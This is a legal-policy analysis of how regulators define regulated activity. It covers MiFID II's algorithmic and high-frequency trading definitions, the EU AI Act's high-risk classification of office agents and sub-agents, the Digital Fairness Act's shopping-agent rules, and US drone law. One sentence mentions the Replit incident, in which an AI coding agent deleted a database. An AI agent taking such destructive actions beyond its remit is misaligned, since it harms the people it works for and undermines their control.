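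The European Commission drew this line in the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front. A "smart" order router that sets any parameter besides the venue counts as algorithmic trading, while a router that only chooses the venue does not. In a published answer to an industry question, ESMA (2022) applied the same line and said that tools that slice an order or redirect its unfilled part to another exchange also count. The line is clear enough, but a single product can fall on both sides of it. If a broker's order screen offers plain routing and slicing in the same menu, a firm's legal status may depend on which option its traders pick.

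MiFID II also leaves a gap that depends on where the software trades rather than what it decides. Its duties refer to algorithmic trading "on trading venues", so they do not cover a bank that uses a similar algorithm to quote prices directly to its clients. In its 2021 review, ESMA saw merit in extending the definition to banks that regularly fill client orders this way. Most of the banks and brokers that responded objected that such quotes endanger only the bank that makes them. Trading venues, which compete with those banks for business, were among those who wanted wider rules.

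### When a trader approves every order

Many firms have a trader authorise orders, singly or in batches, before the software sends them. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) anticipates that some of these firms will claim to be outside the definition because a person approves every order. ESMA rejects this argument, since an algorithm still chose the price or the timing. On ESMA's reading, human intervention takes a firm outside the definition only if people determine every parameter themselves.

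A law on AI agents could borrow this approach. California's July draft of SB 1106 left it unclear whether a coding agent that waits for approval was covered. A clause modelled on MiFID II would treat the agent the same whether or not it waits for approval, because the software chooses the command in both cases. It would also cover software that produces rankings for a clerk who clicks "accept" on several hundred of them a day.

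One weakness of ESMA's reading is that if one automated parameter is enough, the words "with limited or no human intervention" add almost nothing to the definition. A firm could argue that the legislature must have meant something by them. That argument seems slightly stronger in the UK. *Algorithmic trading*, a glossary entry from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists limited or no human intervention as a separate condition, joined to the first by "and". ESMA's briefing can't settle the matter because ESMA (2026) describes it as a non-binding tool for national regulators, but Article 18 is binding and supports ESMA's reading.

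Under the briefing, an investment firm is also fully responsible for third-party algorithms that it uses. If one firm's algorithm generates orders and a second firm executes them, ESMA treats the second firm as engaging in algorithmic trading too. This matters for AI agents because their parts often come from different companies.

### High-frequency trading and the message-rate line

MiFID II also defines a narrower category, high-frequency trading, for firms that trade very fast and in great volume. The technique must have all three of these features:

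1. infrastructure intended to reduce delays, including at least one of co-location (putting the firm's computers in the exchange's data centre), hosting close by, or high-speed direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders under an exchange member's trading code;
2. a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders";
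3. a high rate of messages during the day, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations.

The second condition doesn't contain the word "limited", so a trader who actually approved each order could take a firm out of this category, though not out of algorithmic trading in general. In practice, nobody can review and approve two orders a second all day.

Under the Delegated Regulation, a firm meets the message-rate threshold for high-frequency trading if it sends an average of at least two messages per second in any single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or at least four per second across all instruments on a trading venue. Only messages about instruments with a liquid market count. Messages sent for clients generally do not count, because the Commission had in mind firms that trade with their own money. A firm can ask the venue for a monthly estimate of its rate, based on the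 previous 12 months.

On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours (30,600 seconds), an average of two messages per second comes to 61,200 a day, assuming the average runs over those hours. Firm A sends 61,500 messages a day in one company's shares and Firm B sends 61,000. Both trade their own money and keep fully automated systems in the exchange's data centre. Firm A is a high-frequency trader because it averages 2.01 messages per second, while Firm B averages 1.99 and falls below the threshold of two.

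The averaging is a bigger problem than the 500-message difference, since any threshold has to fall somewhere. If Firm A spreads its messages evenly while Firm B sends all of its messages in the first hour, Firm B sends almost 17 per second during that hour. MiFID II is meant to address the danger of floods of orders overloading an exchange's systems, among others. Firm B is more likely than Firm A to cause an overload, even though it falls outside the category.

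Firm B can't grow much on the same exchange without crossing the threshold of four messages per second. Adding two more companies' shares at 50,000 messages a day each would raise its total to 161,000, or 5.3 per second. It might stay below the threshold by moving some of its trading to a second exchange, because the thresholds refer to instruments on "a trading venue", which suggests that each venue counts separately.

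Firm B might also split its trading with a sister company so that each stays under the limit. The European Commission foresaw one version of this, and its rule still counts the messages if a group passes orders between its companies so that the trading no longer looks like own-account trading. But that clause is aimed at firms that disguise whose money is at stake. It doesn't clearly cover two sister companies that each trade their own money.

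The Commission chose fixed numbers for legal certainty, so that firms and regulators could work out who was covered. ESMA had also considered a threshold that would change with the market. According to *Special report series part four algorithmic and high frequency trading*, from the futures industry's trade association FIA, each venue would have calculated the median lifetime of orders that traders changed or cancelled, and firms whose own median was shorter would have been classed as high-frequency traders. This threshold would adjust automatically as technology got faster, but it would make a firm's status depend on what its competitors do, which the firm can't control and may not know in advance. It would also keep classing firms as high-frequency traders even if the whole market slowed down.

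### The same month of trading, measured several ways

Before the Commission set the thresholds, ESMA's economists tested how much the choice of method mattered. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) used about 10.5 million trades and 456 million order messages from May 2013, covering 100 stocks from nine countries on 12 venues.

The study relied mainly on two methods. The first was a list of firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, compiled from company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, sometimes after talking to supervisors. It contained 20 of the 394 groups in the data. The second was based on behaviour, and counted all of a firm's trading in a stock as high-frequency if the fastest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that stock took less than 100 milliseconds. The study also tried message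 rates and order lifetimes relative to the rest of the venue, and checked how much of the trading came from firms that used co-location.

| Test for high-frequency trading | Share of value traded |
|---|---|
| At least 2 messages per second in a stock | 5% |
| At least 1 message per second in a stock | 15% |
| At least 1 message every 10 seconds in a stock | 48% |
| Firm's main business is high-frequency trading | 24% |
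| Fastest tenth of changes and cancellations under 100 milliseconds | 43% |
| Order lifetime below the venue's 10th percentile | 1% |
| Order lifetime below the venue's median | 30% |
| Firm uses co-location | About 75% |

Every row describes the same trading in the same month. A regulator could have used a defensible test to report either that high-frequency trading was a marginal activity or that it made up nearly half the market.

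Most of the gap between the two main methods comes from investment banks. They carried out 61% of the trading by value, and about a third of that counted as high-frequency under the speed test. A list of specialist firms misses all of it. The speed test can overcount, because it can include a bank's slow trades for clients along with those of its fast trading desk. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound for high-frequency trading's share.

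It matters almost as much whether a participant's trading is classified stock by stock or across the whole venue. The figures for message rates and relative lifetimes count only trading in the stocks where the participant passes the test. If passing in one stock makes all its trading on that venue high-frequency, the two-message test covers 13% of trading instead of 5%, and the median-lifetime test covers 78% instead of 30%. The drafter of an AI law must likewise decide whether a company that runs one risky agent and fifty harmless ones is regulated for all of them or only for the risky one.

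The two-message test also missed most of the specialists. The groups on the list had 181 memberships or accounts on the venues, and only 16 of these reached two messages per second in any of the sampled stocks. The final law would miss fewer, because the Commission later added a threshold for a firm's messages across a whole venue. The economists couldn't test such a threshold because their sample left out most stocks. Even so, two messages per second in a single stock was a high rate for many firms that describe high-frequency trading as their business.

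A German law on high-frequency trading took effect on May 15, in the middle of the month the economists studied. It too used a limit of two messages per second, or 75,000 a day, alongside conditions on infrastructure and automation. On the Deutsche Börse exchange, the listed firms' share of trading fell from 23% to 19% after that date, while high-frequency trading as defined by the speed test rose from 34% to 36%. Two weeks on either side is too short to judge the law, and the economists saw no clear pattern. But someone could have used the first definition to argue that the law had worked, or the second to argue that it had failed.

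### How little the label changed

The main legal consequence of the high-frequency label is that a firm trading its own money loses an exemption and has to become an authorised investment firm. In its 2021 review, ESMA asked national regulators how many firms had needed authorisation for that reason alone, and they reported none.

A firm that wants to trade at this speed will normally be a member of an exchange or have direct electronic access to one, and ESMA expected other parts of the law to require authorisation already in either case. The message rate, which took years to settle, had therefore brought no extra firms into the regulatory system, though it does add record-keeping duties.

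Venues told ESMA that high-frequency trading made up about 60% of share volumes in 2018 and 2019, far more than the two-message test had captured in the 2013 sample. The two figures don't show a trend, because the first comes from venues' own reports under the finished definition and the second from a test on 100 stocks. But the gap suggests that a small trial may be a poor way to predict how many companies a definition will catch.

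### Taxing cancelled orders in France and Italy

France, from 2012, and Italy, from 2013, used definitions of high-frequency trading to impose a tax. They taxed orders that automated systems changed or cancelled within a very short time, once such orders exceeded a set proportion of a trader's orders for the day. Both countries wanted to discourage firms from flooding the market with orders they never meant to execute.

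The French tax applied only to companies operating in France, so a firm trading French shares from London fell outside it. Italy instead taxed trading on the Italian market, which makes moving abroad a much less effective way to avoid the tax. France also exempted market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell and have to update their prices, although market making is one of the classic high-frequency strategies. The software could be identical in all these cases. A better description of high-frequency trading would not have brought the London firm under the French tax, because the firm was excluded by where it operated.

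A test based on cancellations doesn't reliably identify fast trading. Bouveret and colleagues found that the median specialist firm sent about 18 orders for each trade, but a quarter of the firms sent only about three or fewer. Firms that profit from small price differences between related shares can be extremely fast without cancelling many orders, so a tax on cancellations may barely affect them. A slow program that revises its prices every ten minutes can also have a high ratio of orders to trades, so the French and Italian time limits sensibly excluded it.

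### Regulation AT and the "AT Person"

In December 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a full set of rules for trading software. It revised the proposal in November 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020.

The proposal's definition of algorithmic trading resembled the European one. It covered orders where software decided whether to place, change or cancel them, or determined some other feature of them. An order fell outside the definition only if a person entered every parameter by hand and no program had any discretion over it before it reached the exchange. This left little room for the argument about human approval that ESMA had to answer, because approving an order isn't the same as entering it. The definition also covered traders who used ordinary tools.

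A second term, "AT Person", determined who the duties would apply to. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020), a law firm's note, describes it as covering all algorithmic trading firms. Those that traded for themselves would have had to register with the CFTC. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* adds that anyone who traded algorithmically through direct electronic access would also have had to join the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. Swap dealers, fund operators and others already registered with the CFTC would have had to keep copies of their trading source code, which CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena.

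Firms complained that the proposal covered too many traders, and the 2016 revision added a minimum trading volume to exclude smaller ones. The minimum is easy to check and made the regulated group more manageable, but it did not match the group more closely to the risk, because trading volume is a poor measure of how safe a firm's software is. A small firm with a faulty program can still send thousands of mistaken orders before anyone stops it.

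The CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Reg AT), according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects compulsory registration, the detailed risk controls and access to source code without a subpoena. A broad definition gave every firm it covered a reason to oppose the proposal, but many would probably have fought the source code demand under any definition, because trading firms guard their code closely.

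The CFTC instead proposed three principles that require exchanges to protect their markets from disruption by electronic trading. *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year’s final open meeting* (Rosen, 2020) reports that they were adopted in December 2020. The duties fall on exchanges, so no trader has to work out whether it is an AT Person. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented from the proposal. Mayer Brown's *CFTC proposes new risk principles for electronic trading* (2020) reports that he doubted the principles would change anything and worried that leaving key terms undefined would confuse the market. His concern about the terms was reasonable, because the CFTC left exchanges to decide which traders and which software need controls.

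### When nearly everyone is covered

The European definition has continued to work well as technology has changed. MiFID II has no special provisions on artificial intelligence, but a trading system built on machine learning falls within the definition if it sets the price or timing of an order. The definition also covered a rapid shift to algorithmic trading in the bond market without any amendment to the directive. According to ESMA, bond trading on EU venues was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, but algorithms accounted for about 80% of it by the third quarter of that year.

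The drawback of this definition is that it now covers almost every professional trading firm, so supervisors can't use it to identify which ones need attention. ESMA wrote in its 2026 briefing that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Some firms had already asked ESMA in 2021 to vary the duties according to how sophisticated an algorithm is and how much damage it could do. ESMA partly does this in the briefing by expecting more thorough testing from firms with more complex systems.

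The briefing also shows how guidance can widen a definition without any change to the law. It keeps the old exclusion for software that only informs a trader, but its list of activities that count if automated includes analysing market data to determine whether to trade, and models that influence an algorithm's decisions without executing trades. It also lists choosing a venue by cost or speed "beyond simple routing", although the regulation's recitals exclude routers that choose only the venue. A cautious firm will probably treat all of these as covered. There is a decent reason for this mild expansion, since a warning tool that feeds directly into an execution program does more than inform a trader.

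A firm that accepts it is covered can still dispute what counts as one trading strategy. Firms must test each strategy before using it and after any material change, but MiFID II does not specify where one strategy ends and another begins. ESMA warns that firms may group many instruments and venues into one strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. Either practice makes the tests hard to compare. ESMA's briefing now defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable behaviour. This helps, but the firm still chooses how to describe its objective.

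Slicing a large order into small "child" orders causes a similar problem. A firm can't satisfy the controls by checking only the child orders, because each may be within the limit while the total is far above it. ESMA expects limits on the original order as well. A law on AI agents would need the same rule for an orchestrator and its sub-agents.

ESMA has also reduced the benefit of staying outside the definition. It expects even firms that use no algorithms to have controls against mistaken orders, such as limits on an order's size or price. These firms have more freedom over the details, but they still have to do most of the practical work.

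India has used an order rate to exempt small users from a broad category. In a 2025 circular on retail investors who trade through software, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) required those who write their own programs to register them with the exchange, through a broker, only if the programs exceed a set number of orders per second. The circular left exchanges and brokers to set the number with SEBI, so they can change it without rewriting the rule. A limit on orders per second also suits the danger better than Europe's yearly average, because Firm B's busy first hour would count against the firm.

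## Defining AI agents by what they are used for

The EU's AI Act regulates AI agents without naming them. Like MiFID II, it classifies software by the job it does. The Act's main duties apply to an agent if it is an "AI system" and is "high-risk". For most software, whether it is high-risk depends on whether the provider intended it for one of the uses listed in the Act.

### From "AI system" to "high-risk"

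Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on a machine "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt once it is in use, and infers from its input how to produce a result such as a prediction, a text or a decision. Most of this wording excludes very little, since "varying levels" sets no minimum and "may" makes adaptation optional. The important word is "infers". An agent built on a language model qualifies because the model works out its reply from patterns it learned in training. The script that orders 200 boxes almost certainly doesn't, because it follows a rule that a person wrote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the definition.

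Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The second is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a use on the list.

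A chatbot without tools is therefore high-risk if its provider sells it for scoring job applicants. A coding agent with approvals switched off usually isn't, even if it can delete a company's customer database, because general programming isn't on the list. Tools and permissions don't affect the classification unless they indicate the system's purpose. This makes sense for a law concerned with who gets a job or a loan, but the high-risk rules do little about accidents like the Replit database deletion.

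The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) described the omnibus as final in August.

The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the Commission's draft), unless their design later changes significantly. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model or add new tools, so they will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

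### What a general-purpose tool is "intended" for

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This works well for a product with one use, because a company that sells "CV Ranker" can't easily deny that it is meant for hiring. But an office agent that reads email, edits documents and fills in forms has no single purpose, and its provider may never have considered its use in hiring.

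If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. The provider must describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

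A provider could object that the Commission uses foreseeability to decide what the provider intended, although the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The objection has some force if the provider's materials are just vague, but much less if the provider advertises its agent for "any office task", since ranking applicants is an office task.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that because the user decides what a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT does, the user defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider. It fits better when the provider has genuinely ruled out a use and a customer goes ahead with it anyway.

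The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. National regulators will probably follow the final version, though it won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

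### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a general office agent to a haulage firm. The firm advertises for a depot manager, receives 300 applications, and tells the agent to read them all and rank the best 20. Annex III covers systems intended for the recruitment or selection of people, so it covers this use. Who has to comply depends largely on what the software company has written about its product.

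If the software company's website offers help with "everything your office does" and doesn't exclude hiring, its agent is high-risk under the draft. The company has had a provider's duties since before the haulage firm received any job applications, because a provider must classify a system before putting it on the market. The haulage firm has the lighter duties of a deployer.

Terms of use that prohibit using the agent for hiring don't change the result if a video on the same website shows it screening CVs, because the marketing contradicts the terms.

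In the third case, the software company excludes hiring in its terms, sales material and technical documentation, and gives only examples about invoices and meetings. The agent then isn't high-risk when it goes on sale. But the haulage firm changes the agent's purpose by using it to rank applicants, and Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who makes a system high-risk this way. The firm may have to show that a product it didn't build, running on a model it can't inspect, meets the Act's requirements.

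A consistent disclaimer therefore moves the duties to the customer. Applicants still have someone who is formally responsible, but it's the party that knows least about how the agent works. The draft also requires only consistent descriptions and doesn't expressly require the agent to refuse when asked to rank applicants, so a provider could exclude hiring in every document and keep selling the same software. It would have to give up advertising to recruiters, which would hurt some companies but hardly affect one whose customers will discover the use themselves.

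Article 25 also seems to assume that changing a system's purpose is a deliberate business decision, but one employee can change a general agent's purpose by typing a sentence. The haulage firm may not know that it has become a provider, and a regulator would struggle to find out. The two companies could also blame each other. If the software company's disclaimer was too weak, the haulage firm can argue that the agent was high-risk all along and that it didn't change anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions.

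### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if its provider intends it for one of four tasks: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. But the European Commission interprets these categories narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and it expects the system not to materially influence the decision.

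The draft's examples give a fairly good idea of what the haulage firm's agent could do without becoming high-risk.

| What the agent does with the applications | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Files them by the job applied for | Probably | The draft allows a similar system that sorts school applications by grade |
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them | Probably | Procedural, with no view on merit |
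| Tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished report | Probably | Improves completed work without changing the result |
| Marks applications as "useful" or "less useful" | No | A value judgment that affects the assessment |
| Replaces names on a recruiter's finished shortlist | No | Changes the result of the completed work |
| Ranks the applicants | No | Evaluates people, and a ranking isn't merely procedural |

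The ranking fails for a second reason. Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as likely performance at work. An agent probably couldn't choose the 20 best candidates for a job without doing this.

The profiling rule can also affect systems that don't judge applicants. The draft gives the example of a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy. The tool would otherwise be a good candidate for the exemption on past decisions, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system stays high-risk.

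The software company can't get an exemption by requiring a recruiter to confirm the list. Under the draft, human involvement counts only as evidence that the agent's own task is minor.

These exemptions suit a product that does one small task. A general agent might file applications one day and rank them the next with no change to the software, so its provider would have to limit its purpose very precisely to claim that it only files them. The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where customers can check the claim. A regulator can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. Regulators therefore have a record of companies that claim an exemption, but not of companies that deny their product has a listed purpose at all.

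### Splitting the work among sub-agents

The software company might redesign its product so that no single part ranks anyone. One sub-agent extracts the text from each CV. Another checks it against the job advertisement, a third turns the matches into a score, and a fourth sorts the scores. The extraction and the sorting both look procedural on their own.

The European Commission anticipated this in its draft, which treats several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The rule expressly covers "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that the linked parts together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The four sub-agents are therefore one high-risk system, and the exemptions that some of them might have claimed separately no longer apply.

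This answer is better than what most definitions written specifically for agents allow, including California's July draft, because the Commission only has to establish what the parts do together, without finding an agent among them. ESMA similarly expects a trading firm to check a whole order as well as the slices it is split into.

The draft exempts a procedural part that is "genuinely separable", but only if it doesn't structure or feed an output that materially influences the case. The CV reader would lose its exemption because its text goes into the score, but would probably keep it if the text went to a recruiter for filing instead. The program can therefore gain or lose the exemption when somebody connects its output to something else.

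A later paragraph of the draft is broader, probably by accident. Under it, a system loses the exemption if it is part of a set-up that jointly influences a decision "or" is part of complex interconnected systems such as agentic ones. Read literally, the second condition would remove the exemption from any component of an agentic system, including one that only renames files. The paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, instead of paragraph 75, which contains the rule on combined systems. The Commission should correct both points in the final version, because a company that sells small components can't tell from this wording whether they are exempt.

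The harder case is a haulage firm that buys the text extractor from one company and the scoring tool from another, and connects them with a general orchestrator from a third. None of the three companies sold its product for hiring. Under the draft, the combination is high-risk if someone configured it for that purpose, and here the haulage firm did. As with the disclaimer, the Act still covers the system, but the duties end up with the customer.

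### Colorado's test of what the system actually does

Colorado's 2024 statute, SB 24-205, which SB 26-189 replaced in 2026, also listed important decisions. But it classified a system by the part it actually played in them, whatever the provider had intended. Under that wording, the office agent becomes high-risk when the haulage firm uses its ranking to choose whom to interview, regardless of the software company's disclaimers.

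This closes the loophole that the Commission tries to narrow with its rules on marketing, but it gives providers less certainty. Under the EU's test, a provider can work out from its own sales material before launch whether its product is high-risk, whereas under Colorado's the classification may depend on what a customer does a year later. A law could avoid some of the problem by basing the provider's duties on intended use and the deployer's on actual use.

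The lists also differ in detail. Colorado named whole fields, including housing, insurance and lending. Annex III names particular uses within each area, so it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, and it has no general entry for private housing. An agent that ranks would-be tenants by their references and the tone of their emails would have come under Colorado's 2024 list, but it seems to fall outside the EU's unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The EU's list does cover ranking job applicants, and it's hard to believe that ranking tenants is so much less serious.

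A law that covers broad fields is more likely to include uses its drafters did not foresee. It also covers more uses that are trivial, which is why Colorado needed the "substantial factor" test to narrow its law's scope.

### Calculators, spam filters and other ordinary software

Colorado's list of excluded technologies, such as spreadsheets and spam filters, reassures businesses that a broad definition of AI won't cover all their software. But listing technologies by name is a poor way to limit what the law covers, because a product can gain new functions and keep its name. A spreadsheet program, for example, may now include an agent that reads a column of applicants and scores them.

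SB 24-205 dealt with this by withdrawing the exclusion from any listed technology that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. That was sensible, but it made the list almost redundant, because a calculator that played no part in such a decision wasn't high-risk anyway.

The EU's two-step structure makes such a list less necessary. A spam filter that learns from examples is probably an AI system under Article 3(1), but sorting email isn't a listed use, so the high-risk rules don't apply. A broad definition of an AI system does little harm as long as the list of high-risk uses is narrow. The Commission's reading of intended purpose creates a greater risk of scope creep. Under that reading, an email program with a writing assistant could become high-risk because its maker advertised it for all kinds of work without excluding hiring, credit scoring and exam marking.

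Ordinary software also shows where the first step is too narrow. Suppose the haulage firm drops the agent and uses a fixed rule that rejects everyone with less than five years' experience. The rule infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system, and the high-risk duties no longer apply even though software still decides who gets an interview. This is partly justified because anyone can read the rule and challenge it, but a rejected applicant may not be much better off.

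### Uses that are missing from the list

Annex III is an exhaustive list, so a harmful use missing from it isn't high-risk under that route. The drafters wrote the list before companies were selling agents that run servers, negotiate purchases or manage someone's correspondence for months. The Commission has to review the list every year and can add to it, within limits.

The gaps aren't all due to age. The European Commission gives several examples in which a small difference in facts changes the result:

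- A system that checks the personal credit of a sole trader is high-risk. One that checks a company isn't, even if it also assesses the owner who is backing the loan.
- A system that looks for money laundering on behalf of the police can be high-risk. The same kind of system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement entries if an accounting firm runs it to meet its own legal obligations.
- A system that tracks a suspect through camera footage by gait, using a database of stored profiles, counts as biometric identification. One that follows a red scarf or a blue jacket doesn't.

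The last example is the easiest to exploit. The biometric entry is supposed to describe a use, but it also depends on the method, because the system must compare bodily characteristics with a database. A vendor could avoid the entry by selling camera software that follows people by their clothes and bags, which would do much the same job over an afternoon. This software would be less reliable, since it would lose track of anyone who changed coats. A definition based only on purpose, such as "following an identified person through public places", would cover both the biometric software and this alternative.

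The Commission's distinctions are defensible readings of the text it has to apply. Companies can tell from a specific list whether their system is covered, but the list will always leave out similar uses that look just as risky. The alternative, a general category for systems with serious effects on people, would be vague in the same way as Diver's "unreasonable risk" rule for pilots.

### The Digital Fairness Act and agents that buy things

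In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which addresses shopping on a consumer's behalf, a use missing from Annex III. The act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

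Article 3 of the proposal defines an "automated system" rather than an AI agent. It means software capable of acting and making decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without needing human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that the recitals include AI systems under human oversight. The term and the word "capable" resemble wording in UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting, but the proposal attaches substantial duties to the definition.

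Article 26 applies those duties to traders that offer such systems to consumers. The first time someone uses a shopping agent, they must choose whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts (those above a certain price, for example), or none. They can change this choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show key information such as the price and the seller's identity.

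The definition still covers a system when a human approves each purchase, according to Dolejš's Czech trade-press report, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. This avoids the uncertainty about consent in California's July draft. The law regulates the human's role as a setting of the system, so a company can't avoid coverage by changing that role.

Dolejš also reports the law firm Bristows' view that the proposal may cover simple shopping tools with fixed rules, because its definition isn't tied to the AI Act's. A script that reorders washing powder could be an automated system if a company supplies it to a household. Article 26 wouldn't apply to the shopkeeper's stock script, because the article protects consumers. Covering the household script seems reasonable, since the duty to offer a choice about confirmation is easy to meet and is useful whether the software contains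 a language model or one line of arithmetic.

The more demanding rule applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose full autonomy. Providers would find it hard to avoid the rule by rearranging payments. If a provider replaced its commission on each sale with a flat annual fee from the shop, the fee would still create a conflict of interest. The rule may be too broad for a retailer's own assistant, which arguably has a conflict whenever it recommends the retailer's goods. If so, the assistant could never buy anything without asking, whatever the consumer had chosen.

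A company could try to avoid the definition by having its agent compare products, pick one and fill the basket, but leaving the consumer to press "buy" on the shop's page. Software that can't conclude a contract or make any other decision with legal effects probably isn't an automated system, so the special disclosure rule wouldn't apply to a sponsored choice, though the general rules on misleading consumers still would. The proposal also bans conduct that undermines compliance with its digital chapter. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists this ban as Article 29 and describes it as including interface design. A regulator might use the ban against a company that stopped its agent from completing purchases only to avoid the disclosure duty, but it would be harder to use against one that had never offered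 automatic purchases.

Article 26 does not cover financial services. If an AI travel agent books a sponsored flight and adds a sponsored insurance policy, the article might therefore require the consumer's confirmation for the flight but not for the policy.

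## Unmanned aircraft: defining by weight, purpose and pilot

US aviation law applies to "aircraft". Congress defined the word so broadly in 1958 that a judge later objected it would include paper planes. Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have since narrowed the rules for small drones, first by the purpose of the flight and then by weight. Regulators are now also working out who is responsible for a drone that nobody is steering.

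### Pirker and the paper plane

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small model aircraft with a camera around the University of Virginia, taking pictures for a paying customer. *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), an appeal decision by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), recounts the FAA's allegations that he flew it as low as 10 feet, through a tunnel with cars in it, and straight at someone on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. The FAA fined him $10,000 under a rule against operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly.

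Under the statute, any device that someone "invented, used, or designed" for flight is an aircraft, and the FAA's regulations define the word similarly. Patrick Geraghty, the administrative law judge who first heard the case, cancelled the fine in March 2014. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as a separate class, for which it published voluntary safety advice. He wrote that counting Pirker's machine as an aircraft would lead to the "risible" argument that a paper plane or a toy balsa glider was one too, and that whoever threw it was subject to federal flight rules.

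The board reversed the judge in November. It found the definitions "as broad as they are clear", with no exception for models or for machines without a person on board. Pirker had argued that people "use" an aircraft to fly in it themselves, but the board replied that someone who films from a drone is using it for flight too. It also noted that the 1958 text covered devices "hereafter invented". The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight was reckless, but Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015.

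The board never really answered the objection about toys, saying only that the FAA could choose not to bring charges. That suffices for a rule against endangering people, because a paper plane hardly ever endangers anyone. But another federal law requires owners to register every "aircraft" before it flies, and under the same definition that would absurdly include paper planes. As with the electronic agent in American contract law, a definition this broad is harmless only while the duties attached to it are light.

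Ten months after the decision, the board had to interpret its rule requiring operators to report accidents involving unmanned aircraft. NTSB's *Interpretation of Notification Requirements To Exclude Model Aircraft* (2015) excludes model aircraft from that requirement.

### The hobby exemption

Congress had already created an exemption based on purpose, though too late for Pirker's flight. Section 336 of a 2012 statute defined a "model aircraft" as an unmanned aircraft that is capable of sustained flight, stays within sight of the person operating it, and flies for hobby or recreation. It provided that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions:

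1. the flight is strictly for hobby or recreation;
2. the operator follows the safety guidelines of a nationwide community organisation and flies within its programming;
3. the aircraft weighs no more than 55 pounds;
4. it gives way to crewed aircraft;
5. the operator warns the airport before flying within five miles of it.

The EU's AI Act classifies software mainly by what its provider wrote about it, whereas the exemption in Section 336 depended on the pilot's intention, which can change from one flight to the next and leaves no paperwork. Suppose a photographer films a lake for fun on Saturday and sells the footage on Monday. If she first thought on Sunday of selling it, the flight was recreational. If she had the idea before takeoff, the flight was not "strictly" for recreation and she lost the exemption, although the drone, the route and the danger to swimmers were the same.

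In December 2015 the FAA nevertheless required hobbyists to register. Its rule covered drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds and charged each owner $5, and about 760,000 hobbyists signed up, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. Penalties for not registering included up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, challenged the rule without a lawyer and won in May 2017.

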